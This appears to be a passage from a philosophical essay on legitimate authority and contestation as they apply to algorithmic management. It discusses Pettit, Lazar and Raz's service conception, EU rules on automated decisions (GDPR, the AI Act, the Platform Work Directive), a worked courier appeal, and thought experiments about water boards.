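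*Digital Domination* (2025) reports that Sparks and Jayaram argued in 2022 that government by algorithm may protect republican freedom better than government by people, though they recognise that it could also make domination worse. Software has no moods or grudges, so it can protect people from petty tyrants. A courier whose shifts come from a fixed formula need not flatter a dispatcher. But if the company can change the formula overnight without telling her why, she still depends on the goodwill of whoever controls it.

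### Voters as authors, citizens as editors

A state strong enough to protect people from domineering employers could also dominate them. Pettit thinks that it avoids this if the people share control over how it uses its power, and that elections give them only part of that control.

*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004) compares voters to authors and people who challenge decisions to editors. Elections help a society to find policies that serve the common interest. They are worse at stopping policies that serve only a majority, or only the insiders who can influence those in office. An eleventh vote would not have helped the night workers who lost all ten votes to the day shift. With a right to contest the results, they could have asked an impartial body whether the new parking rule had any justification that both shifts could recognise.

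A right of appeal can protect even people who never use it. If a delivery company expects a reviewer to reverse badly supported decisions, it has a reason to check its evidence before it closes an account. Similarly, an editor has some control over a newspaper even on days when she changes nothing, because the writers know she might.

People can contest a decision only if there are reasons behind it, and a vote does not always supply any. Pettit shows this with a logical puzzle that can be adapted to a dismissal. Suppose three managers vote on whether to close a courier's account, which the rules allow for either fraud or persistent lateness. One manager thinks the courier committed fraud but was punctual, another thinks she was late but honest, and the third thinks she did neither. Two of the three vote to close the account, but two also reject the charge of fraud and two reject the charge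 of lateness. If the courier asks why she lost her account, the managers cannot give her a reason that most of them accept. Pettit concludes that elected representatives should make most laws, with only occasional referendums, because a legislature can notice and repair such inconsistencies.

He adds that contestation works only where people share some idea of which considerations are relevant, decision-makers publish their reasons, and different social groups trust the bodies that hear complaints. Under those conditions, someone who loses can attribute the result to bad luck rather than to the power of people who are hostile or indifferent to her.

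This standard is attractive, but it does not establish a duty to obey. A person can have no grounds for resentment and still have no duty to comply, as when she loses a fair raffle. Pettit's argument better supports the conclusion that nobody may hold serious power over people who cannot check it.

### Why those who govern owe explanations

Lazar reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Pettit's idea of freedom. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of interference, and that "domination" combines several concerns that are clearer when treated separately. He appeals instead to people's protection from wrongful interference, their equality with one another, and their collective self-government.

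He begins by claiming that people already use AI to govern. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or beliefs when they cannot do the same in return, and governing as settling, applying and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. For example, American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it could now influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Before, no single person could have done this without going through the legislatures and courts of those jurisdictions.

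Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, extends this to chatbots, which he thinks govern their users when they refuse requests. How much this power matters depends on how deeply it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people one party holds it over. A single refusal to draw a celebrity's face affects a user little and covers little of their life, but a company has considerable power if its rules shape what hundreds of millions of people can get help with.

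Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify governing power. Those who hold it must also use it properly, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and be the right people to hold it, which he calls proper authority. Using it properly means keeping within set limits, following rules that people can know in advance, treating like cases alike, and letting people see the evidence against them and challenge the result. For Lazar, the right people are those the community has authorised through democratic processes.

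The governed must also be able to tell whether these requirements are met. Lazar imagines a town whose computer system chooses 100 residents at random to be litter constables, tells only them, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. She cannot prove that she is a constable, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to act. The town failed to give her authority because it appointed her in secret.

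Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions. The example of the constables gives Lazar only partial support for this conclusion, because a badge would solve the constables' problem without explaining anything. But people could not tell from a badge whether a constable fined everyone who dropped litter or only people she disliked. For that, they would need to know how she made her decisions.

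Lazar thinks those who hold power of this kind owe explanations primarily to the whole community, not just to the person affected, because the whole community authorises that power. They need not volunteer a reason for every decision, but when asked they must be able to give reasons that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. People need to know what rule the system applied, what data it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible for setting it up. They do not need a technical account of a neural network. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, for example, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, and the explanation that mattered was that it had averaged their incomes without a lawful basis.

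### Objections to the duty to explain

Lazar argues that people need to know how a decision was reached, even if it can be shown to be right. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the decision-maker followed the rules or had the authority to decide. Requiring only that right decisions be shown to be right would also leave people without an explanation when a decision was wrong, which is when they most need one.

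A harder objection is that most patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials to show what works, and doctors whose interests are broadly the same as their patients'. Courts have no such test for COMPAS, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail on the program's prediction that he will reoffend, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

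This is a good answer for bail, but it makes the case for explanations much weaker elsewhere. The warehouse's parcel system resembles the drug, because later checks show whether it was right about each parcel. A worker there needs an explanation much less than the defendant does, unless the firm also uses her disagreements with the system to decide whether to keep her.

Lazar argues that people can learn what procedure an official followed, what evidence she had and whether she treated similar cases alike without looking inside her head. This is a reply to some people who say that human decisions are just as mysterious, since people often invent their reasons afterwards. Questions about procedure, evidence and consistency also have answers when an official uses software.

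Secrecy is sometimes useful, too. If a delivery company publishes exactly how it detects fraud, dishonest couriers will learn how to avoid detection. Lazar suggests giving the explanation to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces do with military secrets. That may satisfy the community, but an honest courier who has lost her account can hardly use the explanation to prepare a defence if she isn't allowed to hear it. Her claim to reasons needs a separate argument, and Pettit's applies because she is the one at the platform's mercy.

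Lazar also accepts that his argument applies only where AI systems are used to govern. He thinks they increasingly are, because states leave much online enforcement to private companies and have not yet made rules for many new activities.

### What European law provides

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

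The word "solely" leaves a gap. If an employee approves whatever the software recommends, the company can say that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a European employer nearly always followed an AI manager's advice on dismissals, the advice might count as the decision, though the SCHUFA case did not concern employment.

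In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The court said that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach this result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to one of the kinds of explanation that Lazar recommends. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

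The European Commission originally proposed changing the regulation to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position, but that talks must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in December 2026.

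Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only certain "high-risk" uses, including employment, and gives no right to a review. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment delayed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, but it depends on the same category, so workers may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

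The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes furthest, though only for people who work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. It covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform cannot avoid most of its rules by having an employee approve the software's choice. Most of the rules on automated management protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, provide a trained contact person to discuss it, and answer a request for review within two weeks.

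Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce such systems or change them substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. If the workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform the workers themselves. Consultation is weaker than the co-determination that German works councils have, because the platform can go ahead even if the representatives object.

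Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) says that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, and that employers' groups want the Commission to rewrite parts of the Directive. A directive binds governments, so couriers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their own country has passed a law.

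The online seller whose honest listing the marketplace's software misclassified would rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, since the Directive does not help her. The Act requires larger platforms to tell her why they removed the listing and bars them from leaving her complaint to software alone.

### The United States

An American worker in the same position usually has far fewer rights. Most private employers in the United States may dismiss people at will, for any reason or none, unless doing so breaks a specific law such as the ban on racial discrimination. Many employers have internal appeals, and unions often negotiate them, but no general federal law entitles a dismissed worker to an explanation or a review, whether a human or a program made the decision. This is close to Pettit's example of domination. Couriers who count as independent contractors have even less protection, because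 much of employment law does not cover them.

American law does require decision-makers to give reasons in some other areas. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give rejected credit applicants specific reasons, but the applicants have no right to a review. Federal agencies have more duties than private firms. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) cites a 2024 White House memorandum that directed agencies to provide human consideration and remedies when AI contributed to adverse decisions. A 2025 memorandum replaced it but kept a requirement to offer appeals, where appropriate, for the most consequential uses.

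### A courier's appeal

Suppose that a courier in Turin loses access to her delivery app on 1 March, and that Italian law gives her everything the Directive requires. The platform's software has flagged 14 orders she marked as delivered while her phone was more than 200 metres from the customer's address. The platform suspects she kept the food.

A human must make the decision to close her account. But an employee who confirms 200 closures in a seven-hour shift spends about two minutes on each, which is hardly enough time to review the file. The Directive requires that the staff who oversee these systems have the training and authority to overrule them, and it protects those staff from dismissal for doing so, but it does not specify how long they must spend on a case.

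The written notice could also be useless to her if it mentions only "a breach of our community guidelines", because she cannot tell what to deny. If it lists the 14 orders and the distances, she can see that 11 of the orders went to the same gated estate, where the guard makes couriers leave the food at the entrance. When she calls the contact person, he may be able to tell her what evidence would help, or he may just read the notice back to her.

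On 8 March she asks for a review and sends photographs of the gate. The platform has until 22 March to reply. But if the decision infringes her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, which means by 15 March. It could therefore reply on time and still correct the decision a week late. The Directive's article on human review does not require the platform to keep her account open in the meantime.

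The reviewer compares the photographs with the delivery records, accepts her explanation of the 11 orders and finds that poor satellite reception could explain the other 3. He reopens the account. The platform should also adjust its software to allow for the gate, or it will flag the next courier who delivers there. The Directive requires such changes where they are necessary to prevent further infringements.

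The review could easily have gone differently. The Directive does not require a different reviewer, so the employee who closed the account may also review that decision. He may see only the software's conclusion and not the location data. The duty to correct applies where a decision "infringes the rights" of the worker, so the platform might argue that it made an honest mistake about the facts without infringing any right. She would then have to rely on her contract or on other Italian laws. These review rights may not cover her at all, because they exclude business users under a 2019 regulation that has its own complaint rules. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that member states now want to repeal parts of that regulation.

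Abiri argues that for an appeal to be more than a formality, the reviewer must be impartial, have guaranteed access to the record, and be able to change the rules as well as the result. The company must not be free to choose which cases the reviewer hears. Abiri also wants companies to publish their deadlines and keep a public register of appeals and outcomes, and says that silence should not count as refusal. By these standards, the platform's own review is weak. The courier is better protected outside the company, because the Directive also gives her access to impartial dispute resolution, and a court can order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential material.

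Abiri uses "legitimacy" as Weber did, for public acceptance, which companies can win without deserving it. Abiri cites a survey in China in which people regarded a policy as more legitimate merely because it was put into legal form, even when it was online censorship. A platform could similarly benefit from an appeals page that never leads to a reversal. Abiri's conditions are therefore more useful as a test of whether couriers can really challenge a decision than as a way to make them feel better about it.

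### Delay and cost

Reviews take time and money, and the courier bears much of the cost of delay. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. That is less than €252 a week, and few people earning so little could manage three weeks without pay. It would often be fairer to leave the account open during the review, unless the courier is accused of something dangerous, such as threatening a customer.

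The cost to the platform depends on how many people appeal. Suppose it closes 1,000 accounts a month, 60 of them wrongly, and 300 couriers ask for a review, including 50 of the 60. If each review takes 40 minutes and reviewers cost €30 an hour, the reviews cost €6,000 a month. Suppose the reviewers reopen 45 of the 50 wrongly closed accounts and mistakenly reopen 10 that belong to people who committed fraud. This cuts the platform's mistakes from 60 to 25, at a cost of about €133 for each honest courier who gets her work back, which seems a modest price for restoring someone's living.

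Other orders leave no time for a review. A driver cannot appeal against a speed limit while approaching the sign, and a hospital porter should not wait for a tribunal before moving a patient. It is reasonable to expect people to comply first and complain later in such cases. The right to complain later may even strengthen the case for complying now, since people have less reason to resist a wrong on the spot if they can have it put right afterwards. This does not hold if the harm is irreversible, as it could be when a courier is told to take an icy road.

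### Correcting errors and having standing

A follower of Raz can welcome everything so far. Reviews that reduce the platform's mistakes from 60 to 25 are valuable as quality control, like the supervisor's corrections to the parcel system, and explaining that value doesn't require a separate theory of contestation.

To test this, suppose the platform improves its software until only 4 of the 1,000 closures are wrong. The same number of couriers appeal as before, including 3 of the 4, and the reviewers are as generous as before. They reopen the 3 accounts and mistakenly reopen another 10. The appeals therefore raise the number of mistakes from 4 to 11, and each honest courier who gets her account back now costs the platform €2,000. If appeals are only quality control, the platform has a strong case for abolishing them.

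That case is weaker than it looks from the numbers because, as with the parcels, some mistakes are much worse than others. Wrongly closing a courier's account may leave her unable to pay her rent, which is worse than the few more dinners a courier might steal if her account were wrongly left open. But if the software became good enough, the reviews would do more harm than good even after allowing for this.

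Pettit's argument gives a reason to keep the legal rights to demand reasons and a review, even for people who have been treated correctly. A platform might always have treated two couriers correctly, though only one of them has these rights. The other keeps her job only as long as the platform wants her to, and has to behave accordingly. The courier with the rights can refuse an unsafe delivery or join a union with less fear, because the platform would have to give her a justification for closing her account.

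This also explains why it matters who controls the appeal. If the platform set up the review and can drop it, the courier depends on the platform's goodwill for her protection as well as for her work. A voluntary appeal may correct as many errors as a legal one while it lasts, but it gives her much less standing.

Giving people standing to contest decisions is worth some loss of accuracy, though how much depends on what is at stake. Seven extra mistakes in a thousand seem tolerable when people may lose their livelihoods, especially if most of the mistakes favour the couriers. It would be excessive to hold a hearing whenever a warehouse worker disagreed with an instruction to open a parcel. She has a better claim to challenge how the system treats her over several months, for instance if it always gives her the heaviest parcels.

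A right of appeal does not make a bad rule good, however. If the platform closes the accounts of couriers who refuse to ride through red lights, an impartial reviewer may confirm that a courier refused and that the rule is clear. The courier has then received reasons and a review, but she still had no duty to ride through the light.

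## Whether procedural conditions can be added to the service conception

Good decisions and fair procedure can exist separately: a courier can get a fair hearing under a bad rule, and a warehouse worker can get good instructions from a system that never hears anyone. People who think legitimate authority requires both could reject Raz's service conception, or they could keep it and add procedural conditions. Raz grants that his account may look "too thin", because it relies on so few ideas. Its main test, the normal justification thesis, is only whether people would conform better with their own reasons by following someone's orders. Critics have found cases that seem to pass this test without creating any authority, and an improved theory should also account for them.

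### The financial adviser

Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser who instructs a client about her investments. She would do better by following his instructions than by trusting her own judgement, so by Raz's test he seems to have authority over her. If he tells her to sell some shares and she keeps them, her choice may be foolish, but he has no standing to demand that she sell or to hold her to account afterwards. Darwall thinks nobody has authority without such standing.

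Raz replies that Darwall conflates the power to impose duties with the right to rule. For Raz, a duty is a reason that applies to a person whatever she wants, and that replaces competing reasons. She can have such a duty without owing it to anyone. Darwall answers that duties cannot be separated from demands and accountability, and that Raz's thesis is plausible only where people already have obligations of some kind.

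Even if Raz is right about this, it is odd to say that the client has a duty to sell. Raz can avoid saying so in two ways. He can treat the instruction as conditional, so that she should sell if she wants the best return. She may want something else, such as to avoid companies she thinks are unethical. He can also appeal to the independence condition, since running her own affairs may matter more than running them well, just as choosing her mother's birthday present herself may matter more than choosing the best one. Both replies seem right when the savings are her own.

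### George and the weapons factory

Thomas Christiano's example, adapted from one by Bernard Williams, is harder for Raz to answer. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would be worse at the job than anyone else they might appoint. If he refused the orders he objected to, they would presumably replace him with someone competent. George therefore does most to slow the production of weapons by trying to follow orders, so by Raz's test the Nazis have authority over him.

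Raz's replies about the adviser do not help here, because hindering the production of chemical weapons is not an optional goal, and it matters more than whether George makes his own decisions at work. Raz might object that the Nazis violate the dependence thesis, since they do not base their orders on George's reasons. But that thesis concerns how authorities ought to decide, and an authority that decides badly does not automatically stop being an authority.

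Raz could also repeat that the Nazis have only a power to impose duties on George, and no right to rule him. Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa find even this perverse in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on authority. They think authority of any kind has to belong to a minimally just system of cooperation. Nazi traffic rules, and perhaps parts of the criminal law, might qualify. They regard the rest as thuggery, though George had reason to go along with it.

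### The wrong kind of reason

Darwall explains the problem more generally. Suppose someone offers you a lot of money to believe that the moon is hollow. You now have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but it is the wrong kind of reason for the belief, because it has no bearing on whether the moon is hollow. Darwall argues that Raz shows at most that people would benefit from treating someone as an authority, which is likewise the wrong kind of reason for concluding that he is one.

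Christiano and Sciaraffa think this is too quick. In the moon case, there is a further fact that no payment can affect. But for Raz, to have a duty is just to have a reason that applies whatever one wants and replaces competing reasons. If a doctor's orders give a patient such a reason, the patient has a duty to follow them, and no further fact is needed. Star and Delmas (2011) also agree with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism, though they propose a different account of authority.

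This reply answers Darwall but makes George's case a bigger problem, because George seems to have such a reason to obey the Nazis. Raz gives a better answer to George's case in his work on normative powers, which are powers to change what people ought to do, such as the power to promise. He holds that a person has a normative power only if it is valuable for that person to have it and nothing defeats this value. There is value in George keeping his job, but it is hard to see any in the Nazis having the power to impose duties on him.

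Raz leaves it unclear how this test relates to the normal justification thesis, and George's case suggests that the two can give different results. Some critics also accuse Raz of wishful thinking, because a power can be worth having without existing. It would be good if people could move mountains by willpower, for example, but they can't. His defenders reply that normative powers, unlike physical ones, can exist because they are valuable to have. If they are right, Raz's theory could include procedural conditions, because the value of a body's having power over people may depend on how it makes decisions.

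### Four water boards

The cases of the adviser and George do not show what procedure adds, since nobody votes or appeals in either. Imagine four towns in a drought, each with a water board that tells residents how much water they may use and when. Left to make their own arrangements, the residents of each town would cut their use by 20 per cent. Two of the boards would get them to cut it by 30 per cent, and the other two by only 17 per cent. In each pair, the residents elect one board, which meets in public and hears appeals. The largest landowner appoints the other, which meets in private and hears none. Suppose that, leaving fairness aside, the residents have most reason to save as much water as they can.

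Under Raz's thesis, if fairness is left out, both boards that save 30 per cent have authority and neither board that saves 17 per cent does. Hershovitz would object to two of these four results because, on his view, a procedural condition should take authority away from the landowner's board that saves 30 per cent and give some to the elected board that saves 17 per cent. Giving authority to the elected board through such a condition is much harder than taking it away from the landowner's.

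### Counting fairness among people's reasons

The simplest way to add procedure is to leave the thesis unchanged and count more reasons. The residents have reasons to save water, but on Christiano's view they also have a reason to treat one another as equals by respecting the elected board's decisions. If this reason is weighty enough to make up for three percentage points of water, they conform better with their reasons as a whole by obeying the board.

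Raz comes close to this in the passage on participation that Hershovitz quotes, where he concedes "some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". The word "other" suggests that he counts providing opportunities to participate as part of a government's performance, alongside making sound decisions. Because he concedes only some shortfall, he could probably accept the elected board that saves 17 per cent but not one that saved 5 per cent.

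Counting fairness as a reason helps less with the landowner's efficient board. The residents may have some reason not to support it, but this reason would have to outweigh ten percentage points of water. Fairness does not help with George, because in his example it is already assumed that his reasons for staying in the factory outweigh his reasons for having nothing to do with the Nazis.

Hershovitz thinks Raz cannot take this approach without making the thesis empty. Suppose people ought to obey only rulers whom God has appointed. A defender of the thesis could say that people have a reason to obey those rulers, and so conform better with their reasons by obeying them. The defender could fit whichever theory of legitimacy proved true into the thesis in the same way, so the thesis would no longer be an alternative to any of them.

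Hershovitz points out that Raz does not argue like this himself. Raz denies that a government may choose people's careers for them, even if it would choose better. He could have said that people have a strong reason to choose for themselves, and therefore never do better by obeying. Instead, he treats careers as an exception to the thesis. Hershovitz adds that the thesis concerns people's reasons on the matter an order is about. An order about prescription drugs satisfies the thesis if it leads to better decisions about drugs, whether or not people make those decisions in the way they have reason to.

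The best answer to the charge that the thesis is empty is to restrict the reasons that count. Raz already excludes the order itself, and his defender can also exclude any reason that presupposes the authority in question, such as "the board is entitled to decide". The reason to treat one's neighbours as equals still counts, because people have it whether or not there is a board. The restricted thesis is not empty, because it excludes a king's bare claim that he has a right to rule and still conflicts with Simmons's demand for consent.

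The drugs example fits this answer quite well. People don't ask to vote on prescriptions, and fairness has no bearing on which pill will cure an infection. Fairness does bear on how to share scarce water, because that is partly a question of how neighbours should treat one another.

A drawback of this approach is that it changes why an order replaces people's own reasons. In Raz's original account, a resident sets aside her view about water because the board is better at judging such things. In a democratic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she sets it aside to treat other people as equals, and she should do so even if her view is correct. The board then no longer helps her act on the reasons its order replaced. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. Someone who counts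 fairness among people's reasons can agree, but then gives up much of what made the service conception distinctive.

### Reserving some matters for the group

Raz's independence condition reserves some matters, such as marriage, for individuals. It could be widened to reserve other matters for groups. Under the wider condition, the residents should decide together how to share their water, even if someone else would decide better, so the landowner's board has no authority however much it saves. Supporters of a *public conception of political authority* hold the related view that officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name", which requires their rules to reflect the citizens' perspective.

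This is a natural extension of Raz's theory, since he already accepts that on some matters good decisions are not enough. It also leaves his account of the warehouse unchanged, because nobody needs to decide together which parcels to open. But the independence condition can only take authority away. The elected board that saves 17 per cent still fails the normal justification thesis, so the residents have no duty to follow what they decide, even though they ought to decide together. Raz could add a second principle, that a group's decisions bind its members wherever the group ought to decide for itself. The board would then have authority without satisfying the normal justification thesis.

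We also need an account of which matters belong to a group and who its members are. Hershovitz lists both among the questions a theory of democratic authority must answer, but does not try to answer them. If everything that affects a town belonged to its residents, judges and water engineers would have no authority of their own.

A wider independence condition deals with George's case, but not convincingly. A country's people should perhaps decide together whether to make chemical weapons, and the Nazis did not let them. But if a fair majority had voted for the factory, George would still be obeying in order to hinder it, and it would be just as strange to say that his usefulness as an incompetent manager gave his employers authority over him.

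### Conditions on whoever gives the orders

In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams argues that Raz looks at only one side of the relationship. Raz asks when it makes sense to defer to someone, but Adams also asks when a person may demand deference, given that those who defer put themselves at that person's mercy. Adams uses the example of a stranger in the street who tells a smoker to stop smoking. The smoker may well reply, "Just who do you think you are?", since the stranger is right about smoking but has no business giving orders.

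Adams proposes four conditions. The person who receives the orders must already have a duty weighty enough to override her right to decide for herself. She must be more likely to fulfil this duty by following the orders than by following her own judgement, which is essentially Raz's thesis limited to duties. The person giving the orders must understand and accept the responsibility of command. Finally, that person must be trustworthy enough, given how much the orders could harm the recipient. He uses "trustworthy" to mean competent and committed to acting for the right reasons.

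His main example is a walker and a doctor who come across badly injured hikers in a remote forest. The walker has a duty to help, and will help more by doing what the doctor says. If the doctor is well-meaning and takes responsibility for her instructions, she has authority over him. If she is mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she has no authority over him, even if she is just as skilled. In that case, he should check her instructions against his own judgement as best he can.

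The four conditions give the right result for George. The Nazis serve his reasons only by accident and have no commitment to them, so they are not trustworthy in Adams's sense. The conditions also give the right result for the adviser, because the client has no duty to invest her savings well. But if she is investing money that she holds in trust for a nephew, she does have such a duty, and an honest and competent adviser who took responsibility for his instructions might satisfy all four conditions. Most people would still say that the decision is hers. Adams allows that people can fulfil some duties only by making their own decisions, and he could say that a trustee's duty is one of these. In that case he needs something very like Raz's independence condition.

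None of Adams's conditions mentions procedure, but he brings it in when he discusses institutions. An institution has no conscience, so whether it keeps to the right reasons depends on how people have designed it. Constitutional limits, checks and balances, public justifications and ways of holding officials to account all help. The landowner's board has none of these, so it has no authority, although it saves a lot of water. A panel of unelected engineers might have authority if it published its reasons and a court could overrule it. Adams's conditions therefore support contestation more than participation.

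Adams considers the objection that he has described what makes a good commander, not what makes someone a commander at all. He replies that parents who abuse a child lose their powers over her, although they need not be model parents to have those powers. The comparison is fair. A more serious limitation is that his conditions, like a wider independence condition, can only take authority away. The elected board that saves 17 per cent fails the second of his conditions.

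He also has to explain why people often ought to do what an untrustworthy government tells them. His example is a law on storing industrial chemicals. Citizens may have to follow it because it is a good guide to safe storage, even if the government has no standing to demand it. Similarly, the residents under the landowner's efficient board should keep to its limits because the limits are sensible, which is a reason to treat the board as a good adviser.

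### Separating a justified power from a legitimate one

Andrei Marmor suggests keeping Raz's test but claiming less for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites his 2025 work, he distinguishes justified from legitimate authority. A justified authority has the power to impose duties, but it is not legitimate if there are compelling moral reasons, all things considered, against its having that power. In Marmor's earlier account (2010), an institution's rules first give someone the power to issue orders, and whether people ought to comply, all things considered, then depends on their further reasons.

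On this approach, the landowner's efficient board can impose duties on the residents, but it is not legitimate. The residents ought to keep to the limits it sets and may also campaign to abolish it. This fits what many people think about competent but undemocratic governments, and it lets procedure matter without changing Raz's test. But the elected board that saves 17 per cent fails Raz's test, so it has no power to impose duties, and the question of its legitimacy does not arise.

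The approach also implies that the Nazis can impose duties on George. Its supporters can add that the Nazis' authority over him is illegitimate, but this may not be enough. Suppose George receives an order he can ignore without anyone noticing, and he ignores it. Few people would say he failed in a duty. Raz might answer that the Nazis' power does not cover such orders. But it would then cover only the orders George must follow to keep his job, and it is simpler to say that he has a reason to keep his job than that the Nazis can impose duties on him.

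People can change each other's duties without exercising authority. Someone who steps in front of a car gives the driver a duty to stop, but does not give an order. The Nazis' hold over George looks more like this than like authority. Christiano and Sciaraffa allow that the dispute might be only about words, as long as everyone keeps the distinctions in view. But the dispute is about more than words if having authority implies that ruler and subject share, in some way, the reasons behind the orders, as George and the Nazis plainly do not.

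### Trading procedure against quality

The remaining approach, which Hershovitz calls a hybrid theory, tests both decisions and procedure. Which water boards have authority under it depends on the details. Suppose a fair procedure makes up for a shortfall of five percentage points, and an unfair one counts against a board by the same amount. Since the residents would save 20 per cent without a board, an elected board needs to save at least 15 per cent and the landowner's at least 25. The elected board that saves 17 now has authority, but so does the landowner's board that saves 30.

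The landowner's efficient board would lack authority only if procedure were worth more than ten points. But then an elected board could have authority while saving less than 10 per cent, under half of what the residents would save by themselves. So a simple exchange rate gives at least one answer that Hershovitz would probably reject, since he objects both to silencing people and to disastrous decisions.

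A better hybrid theory would set a minimum for both procedure and the quality of decisions. A board that heard no one would have no authority, however much water it saved, and an elected board would lose its authority if it saved less than, say, 15 per cent. Above these minimums, one could be traded against the other. This theory gives the verdicts Hershovitz wants, but largely because the minimums were chosen to produce them. Hershovitz leaves the proper balance open. Raz's thesis explains why good decisions matter to the person who has to obey them, and a hybrid theory needs a similar explanation for each of its parts.

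In the table, "authority" means that the residents have a duty to keep to the limits because the board set them.

| Approach | Good decisions, fair procedure (elected, saves 30%) | Good decisions, unfair procedure (landowner's, saves 30%) | Poor decisions, fair procedure (elected, saves 17%) | Poor decisions, unfair procedure (landowner's, saves 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz's thesis with fairness left out | Authority | Authority | None | None |
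| Fairness counted among people's reasons | Authority | Authority, unless propping up the board is worse than losing the water | Authority, if fairness is worth more than three points | None |
| Wider independence condition | Authority | None | None | None |
| Adams's four conditions | Authority, if the board accepts its responsibility | None | None | None |
| Justified power separated from legitimate power | Justified and legitimate | Justified but not legitimate | No power | No power |
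| Hybrid with minimums | Authority | None | Authority | None |

Only two of these approaches give authority to the elected board that saves 17 per cent. One counts fairness as a reason the residents already have, and the other makes procedure a separate part of the test. Procedure is therefore fairly easy to add to the service conception as a limit on authority, but anyone who thinks a fair procedure can create authority has to change what the conception says about why people should obey.

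### Accounts that drop the thesis

*Authority and Control* (Viehoff 2025, draft) replaces Raz's thesis with a test based on the value of control. A head chef who can tell her staff what to cook, and change her mind when guests find the fish bland, can plan a whole meal in a way that separate cooks could not. Her control has value beyond that of any particular dish. On Viehoff's account, orders bind a person when it is valuable for someone to control her actions just by giving orders, and she has an undefeated reason to help make this possible. If she also has good alternatives, the orders bind her only as long as she chooses to go along with them.

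The adviser's authority is at most optional, since the client can let him decide and can stop whenever she likes. Viehoff compares him to a football coach whose player could try to win matches by individual brilliance but has decided to do as the coach says. Viehoff thinks the law cannot be optional like this, because it could not settle disputes peacefully if the parties were free to opt out.

On his account, procedure is one of the things that can make control valuable. If two friends find some treasure and disagree about how to share it, it is valuable for an impartial third person to decide, even if she decides exactly as one of the friends would have. A town might similarly benefit from having an elected board settle its water disputes, even if it could have saved a little more without one.

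Viehoff also separates binding orders from legitimate ones, much as Marmor does. In an example from David Estlund, a dictator will kill ten innocent people if his ministers disobey his child. Viehoff holds that the child's orders bind the ministers, but that the ministers have a moral complaint about being in this position. He would presumably say the same about George, and so accept a conclusion that Christiano and Sciaraffa find perverse. Hershovitz's objection that a broad reading of Raz is empty may also apply to Viehoff's test, since control can be valuable to anyone and in any way.

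Hershovitz later moved further from Raz. In *The Role of Authority* (2011), he argues that authority has no characteristic function, and that even if it had one, being able to perform it would not be enough to give anyone authority. He proposes looking instead at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and asking whether the practices those roles belong to are justified.

This gives a simple explanation of the adviser's case, because an adviser's role does not include giving orders. It also explains the case of George, whose employers have roles in a practice that nobody could justify. But we need a standard for judging practices, and the obvious candidates are how well they work and how fairly they treat people. Deciding whether the landowner may appoint a water board requires asking whether that practice is justified, which raises the same disagreement about results and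 procedure.

### Cases that would decide the matter

A harmless act of disobedience would help distinguish these approaches. Suppose a resident waters her garden on a forbidden day because she believes it will waste no water. She cannot be sure, but she turns out to be right, and nobody else is affected.

If she lives under the elected board that saves 17 per cent, her neighbours still seem to have a complaint against her. They had their own ideas about when to water and gave them up when the board decided. If their complaint is sound, a fair procedure can create a duty even where there is none under Raz's original test, and Adams's conditions, a wider independence condition and Marmor's distinction are all incomplete. Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong can keep Raz's test as a minimum and use procedure only to limit authority.

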